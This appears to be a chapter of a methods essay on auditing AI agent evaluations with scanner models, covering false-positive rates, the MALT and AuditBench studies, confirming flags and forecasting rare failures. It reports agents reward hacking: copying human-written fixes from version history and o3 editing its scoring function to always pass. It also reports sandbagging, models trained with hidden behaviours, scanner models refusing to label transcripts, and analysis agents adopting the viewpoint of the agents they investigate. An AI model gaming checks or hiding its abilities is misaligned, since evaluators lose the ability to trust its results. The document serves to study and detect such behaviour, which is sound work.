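The scanners found flaws in widely used benchmarks. In one CORE-Bench task, the agent had to run three programs and report the labels of two lines in the resulting plot. The agent read the labels in the plotting code and never ran the programs. Other CORE-Bench tasks had so few plausible answers that guessing worked. Models sometimes gave a p-value as "<0.05" without doing the analysis, because that is what papers usually report. The scoring could also be too strict, rejecting "light blue" when the expected colour was "blue".

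On SWE-bench Verified, some agents found the human-written fix in the project's version history. One copied the fix, including its explanatory comments, so it is very unlikely to have solved the problem independently.

Other flags were systematically wrong. In CVE-Bench, agents must break into vulnerable web applications, and the ground truth scanners flagged almost every run, probably because looking for hidden information is part of the task. The flagged runs included one in which the agent seemed to remember a secret key from its training. The human grader was unsure whether using such public knowledge was a flaw, and gave that run a 1.

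A scanner's overall score can also hide poor results on one kind of case. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (Santano, 2026) describes an Inspect Scout scanner that checks whether a model's answer follows from its visible reasoning. On a benchmark of 60 labelled transcripts, its overall sensitivity was 71% and its precision 96%. It caught most reversals, where the reasoning points one way and the answer goes the other, but it correctly identified none of the five transcripts in which the reasoning contradicted itself. Five examples are too few to establish that the scanner always fails on such cases, but they show that an average F1 can't replace results for each kind of case. The choice of model mattered here too. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed many of the subtler cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash often failed to return a usable verdict, so Santano switched to Claude Opus 4.6.

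### When bad transcripts are rare

Even a much better scanner than the judge in the lying example will produce mostly false alarms if the behaviour is rare. If 1% of 10,000 transcripts are bad, a scanner with 98% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate (the share of clean transcripts that it flags) will flag about 98 bad transcripts and 495 clean ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
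| Bad | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 593 | 9,407 | 10,000 |

Of the 593 flags, 98 are real, so precision is about 17%. For half of the flags to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1%.

The scanner is still worth running. At 15 minutes per transcript, reading the flagged ones takes about 148 hours, compared with 2,500 hours for all of them. Many teams don't have 148 hours either, and may be tempted to have a second model check the flags. If the second model has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, 96 real cases and about 25 false alarms will remain, a precision of 79%. If it repeats half of the first scanner's false alarms, about 248 false alarms will remain and precision will be 28%. The GPT-5.4 and Sonnet results show that different models don't always make the same mistakes.

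### Testing scanners on known misbehaviour

Rare behaviour also makes scanners hard to validate, because evaluators need enough bad transcripts to test them on. METR's *MALT* (2025) introduces a collection of agent transcripts that people have reviewed and labelled. METR built the collection because it had no reliable way to check its own scanners. It covers behaviour that can spoil an evaluation, mainly reward hacking, where an agent cheats to get a better score, and sandbagging, where it hides what it can do. Some examples occurred naturally, and others came from prompting the model to misbehave. The collection also includes many runs that reviewers confirmed were harmless, which evaluators need to measure false alarms.

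In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) reran METR's tests in October with two of the original scanner models, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest models caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. In one case that every model caught, OpenAI's o3 edited the function that scored its work to always return a pass, and said so in its visible reasoning.

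The sandbagging figure is harder to apply to real sweeps. Researchers typically produce sandbagging cases by instructing a model to sabotage a task and then editing the instruction out of its reasoning. A model that sandbagged without being told to might leave fewer clues, or different ones. Any labelled collection also leaves out the cases that no reviewer noticed, so the sensitivity measured on it is probably too high.

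Two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. A scanner's refusals are easy to overlook in an automated sweep, because if the software treats a missing verdict as "no flag", the unlabeled transcripts will look clean.

Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are extremely useful for estimating how common a behaviour is, but aren't a feasible way to catch nearly every case, because each attempt to miss fewer cases creates more false alarms.

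I think this is right for common behaviours but too optimistic for rare ones, where the corrected rate depends heavily on specificity. Suppose the scanner above has a false-positive rate of 5%, but the evaluators believe it is 4%. If 20% of transcripts are bad, the corrected estimate will be 20.9%, which is close enough for most purposes. If 1% are bad, it will be about 2.1%, more than double the true rate.

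*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) used scanners on 8,600 transcripts of real coding work to find out how often agents misbehave outside tests. Real use avoids the problem of evaluation awareness, but researchers have more difficulty establishing which flags are correct because nobody planted the misbehaviour or set the task in advance.

### An investigation too large to read

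In August 2026, METR (2026) published an independent investigation of the July incident in which OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's systems. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts to go through, many of them millions of tokens long, along with some 1.2 million file fragments from a message board the agents had used. Semafor compared the transcripts alone to 10,000 novels. The investigators had six days on site, so they used AI agents to do much of the reading.

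The analysis used roughly $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI supplied. This was ten times the cost of the entire Holistic Agent Leaderboard sweep and came to about $300 per transcript, although some of the credits went on the message board. METR also had to ask for its limit to be raised from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

METR calls its analysis agents "often-unreliable" and warns that they may have made errors it didn't catch. Hall and Thompson recount that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and that its analysts' biases probably influenced METR's own impressions. METR also had no protection against an analysis agent that deliberately misled it. Asking a second agent to check the first helps little if both share the same bias. In a case Semafor describes, one analysis agent failed to clearly identify an attacker's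 conduct as malicious, and a second, asked to look again, suggested that the first might have been too harsh.

Ryan Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called it a "slop-vestigation". He pointed out that the agents doing the analysis were about as capable as the agents they were investigating. His main conclusion was that there are no good methods for understanding what large groups of agents are doing or trying to do.

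Some of METR's findings are more reliable than others. If an analysis agent reports that a particular agent took a certain action, a person can open the transcript and check. A claim about what hundreds of agents were generally trying to achieve is much harder to check, because it depends on how the analysts read and summarised everything else. Some of the relevant communication was also missing from the data.

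### The analyst's choices

People who use scanners must choose the scanner model, the rubric, whether to label single actions or whole transcripts, and which statistics to run on the labels. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, warn that choices that each seem reasonable can together produce a finding nobody can reproduce. Three scanner models, three rubrics and two ways of dividing a transcript give 18 possible analyses, so an analyst who tries several and reports only the most interesting one can easily report a chance result.

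Transect is an open-source package built on Inspect Scout that records these choices. Evaluators write a configuration for a family of evaluations, which gives the context of the task and defines the behaviours they want to label. They supply the scanner models and settings separately. The software places everything on one timeline, with one turn for each agent output, and links every label to the turns it came from. A reader who doubts a label such as "testing a hypothesis" can go straight to the passage.

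The package can run one model several times, or several models once each, and report how often the runs agree. Pilditch and colleagues say that agreement doesn't make a label valid. Rerunning the models may give different labels, so evaluators should save the original ones. Evaluators can also change the names of the categories while keeping their definitions. If the labels change a lot, the scanner was probably responding to the names.

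The demonstration of Transect uses a single run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had to carry out a machine learning project and write a paper about it. The run produced almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them from 79 sub-agents that did delegated work, so somebody who read only the main agent's output would have missed most of the text. The timeline showed mostly operational work and writing, with little sign of a sustained period of coming up with hypotheses, which a grade for the finished paper would not have shown.

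A single run is weak evidence of how the model usually does research, and the absence of a hypothesis stage depends partly on how the evaluators defined that stage. The sub-agent labels need particular care because Transect's built-in scanner classifies each sub-agent by the instructions it received, which may differ from what it did.

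## Confirming a flagged result and reading an empty one

A flag can come from the model, the software around it, the judge or chance. Evaluators confirm a flag by ruling out the other explanations one at a time, starting with the easiest to check. In the lying example, the judge marked 12% of model B's runs with the browser as lies, compared with about 6% in the other eight cells, and this flag is still unresolved.

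### One flag in six steps

1. Read the transcripts. A person reads all 120 flagged runs in the cell and the 60 flagged runs from model A with the browser. In 30 of model B's runs, the assistant told the user that the backup had finished, and the status page it had opened showed the same thing. Those don't look like lies.
2. Rule out a harness fault. The logs show that a caching error gave 50 of the cell's 1,000 runs an old copy of the status page. The company fixes the error and repeats all 50 runs. Repeating only the 30 flagged ones would give bad results a second chance and leave good results alone. Five of the new runs get flags, so the cell now has 95.
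3. Rescore with a second judge and a person. A judge from another developer flags 80 of model B's runs and 47 of model A's, so the gap doesn't depend on one judge. A person who can't see the model's name or the verdicts finds lies in 48 of model B's 95 flagged runs and 11 of model A's 60. The first judge therefore raised about as many false alarms on one model (47) as on the other (49), and the excess consists of real lies.
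4. Repeat with fresh samples. The company runs the 100 scenarios ten more times on both models, in shuffled order. The judge flags 89 of model B's new runs, and a person finds lies in 41 of them, compared with 11 for model A. The company reports the 41 and leaves out the original 48, since extreme results tend to shrink on a retest.
5. Reword the scenario. Somebody who hasn't seen the flagged transcripts rewrites all 100 scenarios with new wording, users and file names. Model B lies in 38 of 1,000 runs. A drop to model A's level would have suggested that a phrase in the original scenarios was responsible.
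6. Change one factor at a time. Of the 41 fresh lies, 30 came from ten scenarios in which the status page never loads. The company runs those ten scenarios 20 times each in several versions.

| Version | Lies in 200 runs |
|---|---|
| Model B, original scenarios | 60 |
| The page loads and shows that the backup failed | 3 |
| The user no longer mentions a deadline | 57 |
| A file-checking tool replaces the browser and also fails | 62 |
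| Model A, original scenarios | 6 |

Model B often reports success when it can't check the result. The browser mattered only because it failed more often than the other tools. The company should therefore stop describing this as a browser problem and stop trusting the results in model B's other two cells, which may have looked normal only because no tools failed there.

The second judge in step 3 should be a different model. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, GPT-5.4 mistook a simulated customer's replies for leaked answers, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't. Repeated runs of one scanner model also agreed with each other more than different models did. The person should read extra borderline cases. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), which estimates failure rates by repeating a prompt under fixed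 settings, recommends this because the estimate is sensitive to where the rubric divides safe answers from failures.

If the company had set a limit on lying in advance, it could also test the fresh flag rate against that limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the earlier formula for the observed rate to convert a limit on lying into a limit on flags. With a false-positive rate of 5% and a sensitivity of 90%, a 2% limit on lying becomes a 6.7% limit on flags. Model B's flag rate of 8.9% exceeds that limit by more than two standard errors, ignoring clustering and the uncertainty in the judge's two error rates.

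### Planted cases and null controls

Evaluators can test the whole screening process in the same way as a single judge, by giving it cases with known answers. At the start, they mix in runs or models that really have the problem, then count how many of these planted cases reach the final report. Each stage loses some. If the judge catches 90% of lies, the statistical screen keeps 80% of those and the readers recognise 90% of what they see, the whole process has a sensitivity of only 65%. A small test gives only a rough estimate of sensitivity. Catching 18 of 20 planted cases is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from 68% to 99%.

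A null control contains no difference to find. For example, evaluators can run one configuration twice under two names and ask the team to compare the "two models". With 20 such pairs and a 5% significance level, the team would be expected to flag about one pair. Six or more flags would occur by chance in only about one in 3,000 such tests, so a result like that would mean the process is producing false differences, perhaps because its standard errors ignore clustering. The people who check flags shouldn't know which cases are planted and which are controls, or they will treat them differently.

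A process needs both tests because neither error rate is informative alone. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures the strength of a clean result as evidence by comparing how often a procedure finds a problem in a bad model with how often it finds one in an acceptable model. If it finds a problem in 90% of bad models and 10% of acceptable ones, a clean result is nine times as likely from an acceptable model as from a bad one. An evaluator who started at even odds should then put the chance of a bad model at 10%. If the procedure instead wrongly flags 85% of acceptable models, the same clean result lowers that chance only to 40%.

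These percentages are illustrative, and the second is hard to measure because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. Kaur says laboratories routinely build reference models with a known capability but almost never report how often their procedure detects it. Kaur also warns against inflating the number of trials. An expert who sends 100 messages, each adapted to the last reply, has completed one trial, and a second trial means starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information.

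### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. Sheshadri and colleagues describe two games from 2025. In one, three of four human teams found a hidden objective related to exploiting rewards. In the other, auditors who could only chat with the models couldn't identify which ones were hiding their abilities. Games between people are hard to repeat because the auditors know the answer afterwards.

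Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so that they could run thousands of audits. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations and secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess.

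The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote up to 25,000 tokens while investigating and then made ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. Each combination of model and tool got 16 audits.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Prompts for the model to write the user's side, from a helper model | 53.2% |
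| Opening words for the model's reply, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The training method affected audit success about as much as the tool did. Averaged over tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with weaker training against confession, and 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations with stronger training of this kind. In the latter group, which was the hardest to audit, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

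Some tools hurt the agent's performance by creating false leads. Models adjusted towards honesty often produced false confessions of misalignment, and the agent spent its time on these. In other cases, the agent misread the evidence it had. Petri's summaries of one model described its planted behaviour, enthusiasm that grew during the conversation, but the agent reported sycophancy.

Repeating an audit helps less than the averages suggest. Five audits would find a behaviour about 71% of the time if each had an independent 22% chance of success, but success depends heavily on the behaviour. With ordinary chat, the agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits and excessive deference to users in only 17. With Petri's transcripts, it found the concern for animal welfare in 37 and the deference in 41. A second audit would therefore probably help more with a different tool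 than with the same one.

These results come from one small auditor with a short budget, and a stronger model would probably do better. But allowing ten guesses is lenient, since a list of common quirks will sometimes include the right one. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the success rates also don't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a normal model.

Planted behaviour may be easier to find than natural behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow training used to plant a behaviour changes a small and readable part of a model, while a worrying tendency that emerges from ordinary training may be more diffuse. Pope and colleagues also planted personas chosen to be conspicuous. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* reports a similar gap for single transcripts. Many agents given the correct answers did the task honestly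 anyway, so their transcripts showed little. Scanners caught almost every case in which the instructions made the agent reveal that it had the answer, but those cases were much less realistic. Sensitivity measured on planted cases is therefore best treated as an optimistic estimate.

### What an empty result rules out

Suppose a sweep produces no confirmed flags. If a fraction p of runs contain a violation and the process catches a fraction s of them, each run has a probability of p × s of producing a confirmed flag. The chance of none in n independent runs is (1 − p × s)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives approximately

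n = 3 ÷ (p × s).

If evaluators find no violations in about 3/p runs, they can rule out a violation rate of p or more at 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Violation rate to rule out | Every violation caught | 80% caught | 50% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 runs | 75 | 120 |
| 1% | 300 | 375 | 600 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 3,750 | 6,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 37,500 | 60,000 |

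*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* uses 75 for human readers and 120 for scanners at a 5% rate, assuming that readers catch 80% of violations and scanners catch 50%. It also assumes that people check every flag, so that no false alarms remain.

If evaluators overestimate the sensitivity, they will set the upper limit on the rate too low. At an assumed sensitivity of 80%, 75 clean transcripts appear to rule out rates above 5%, but if the true sensitivity is 40%, they rule out only rates above 10%.

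The runs also have to be independent. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of runs per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. If 120 transcripts come from 12 scenarios with ten runs each and the correlation is 0.1, they count as about 63 independent transcripts. At 50% sensitivity, they rule out rates above roughly 9.5%. Kaur calls using the adjusted number a first approximation and recommends modeling the clustering itself for the published interval.

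Finally, the bound applies only to the population that the runs represent. Suppose all 480 configurations in the earlier grid get ten runs each and nothing turns up. At 80% sensitivity, the 4,800 runs limit the average rate over the grid to about 0.08%. But the ten runs of any one configuration rule out only rates above about 32%, so an individual configuration could still be badly broken.

The same problem arises between a test set and real use. Kaur compared the prompts in two benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of word overlap, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries, so the benchmarks don't represent ordinary traffic. They may still resemble what attackers send, as their designers intended, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

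Within these limits, an empty result can be strong evidence. By Kaur's calculation, a clean result on AdvBench's 520 prompts shifts the odds towards a harm rate of 0.5% rather than 1% by a factor of about 14. The same result shifts the odds towards 0.05% rather than 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. Evaluators can also report an upper bound on the harm rate, which is much more useful than saying only that they found no harmful outputs. For zero harmful answers in 520, the bound is 0.57%, assuming independent prompts and a perfect judge.

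### From a thousand runs to ten million uses

A behaviour that occurs in 1 in 10,000 runs has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 1,000 test runs, but it will appear about 1,000 times in ten million uses. If a developer finds nothing in testing and a failure is reported after release, that doesn't necessarily mean the testing was bad.

Importance sampling can estimate such rates without tens of thousands of runs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activations, samples answers from it, and weights each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, the method can estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 for a given query. It requires access to the model's internals and deliberately produces many harmful outputs, which Schwarzer and Niekum warn may itself be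 dangerous when the failures are severe.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the behaviour being tested for. Many queries that the model seems to refuse have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. These probabilities show how close the model came to failing, even if every answer in the test is clean.

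The method assumes that the highest probabilities follow a pattern from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes. For an elicitation probability p, the score −log(−log p) rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries, so −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

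Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. In base 10, −log p has gone from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. Continuing the pattern gives:

| Queries | −log p | Highest elicitation probability to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 0.6% |
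| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 2.1% |

Jones and colleagues tested this kind of forecasting on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 72% were that close over a wider range of test and deployment sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

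The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these experiments used the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, because that takes little compute. A smaller experiment with sampled answers, which are closer to what evaluators care about, had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude.

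The forecast fails when real use contains a rare kind of query that the test lacks. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to toxic prompts from real conversations, scored by the chance that the reply would begin with an offensive word. It underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tested. In one example, 250 test prompts gave a forecast for 2,050 others that was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, even though the second set was only about eight times as large. (They chose this example to illustrate a large error.)

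This is because the line describes only the kinds of query that were tested. In another of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. No forecast from the common prompts could have predicted what the attacks would do. They propose training the model until its worst cases are easier to forecast, which worked on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

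Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead, and they assumed that users would send the same kinds of query as in the test, but attackers change their queries when the old ones fail. A low forecast is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, though a high one is still a good reason to fix the model before release.

### Registering the analysis and releasing the logs

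Every calculation above assumes that the evaluators would have published whatever they found. If a company tries several judges, cutoffs and rules for failed runs and publishes only the lowest rate, a reader can't correct for the rates it left out.

Advance registration means publishing a dated plan before the results exist. Kaur proposes that developers register the categories of harm, the rates they want to be able to detect, the sampling plan and the decision criteria. The proposal is based on medicine, where early approvals treated a lack of observed side effects in small trials as evidence of safety. Medicine later came to require registered trials with enough participants.

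Evaluators searching for unknown behaviour can't name their hypotheses in advance, but they can still register the budget, the statistical test and the rule for what counts as a flag. For the flag on model B, the natural time to register is between steps 3 and 4, when the company knows what it is looking for but hasn't yet drawn the fresh samples. It would write down the comparison with model A, the number of runs, the version of the judge and the difference that would count as confirmation. It can still report anything it notices afterwards, labelled as exploratory.

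Registration doesn't stop a company from running the test privately first and registering only if it likes the result. Released logs help with this, especially if they include every run and the harness numbered the runs in order. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* comes with its scanners and its transcripts from 11 evaluations, and Sheshadri and colleagues released their models, training data and auditing agent.

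Releasing full logs isn't always sensible, because they can contain dangerous instructions, private data or benchmark answers that future agents may find. In those cases, a developer can give an outside evaluator access to the complete logs and publish the counts.

Current practice falls well short of this. According to NPR, developers' system cards for new models often give little detail about how they reached their results, and no standard governs what evaluators' reports include. "Transparency is quite poor overall right now," said Stosz of Transluce. Several evaluation organisations have adopted a voluntary standard, AEF-1, which asks about testing conditions and conflicts of interest, and some publish their reports in full.

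Even basic counts are often missing. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials. That result, from Claude 2's model card, was four harmful cases in 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many were harmful. A reader can therefore calculate the share of prompts that produced a harmful answer, but not the share of answers that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.
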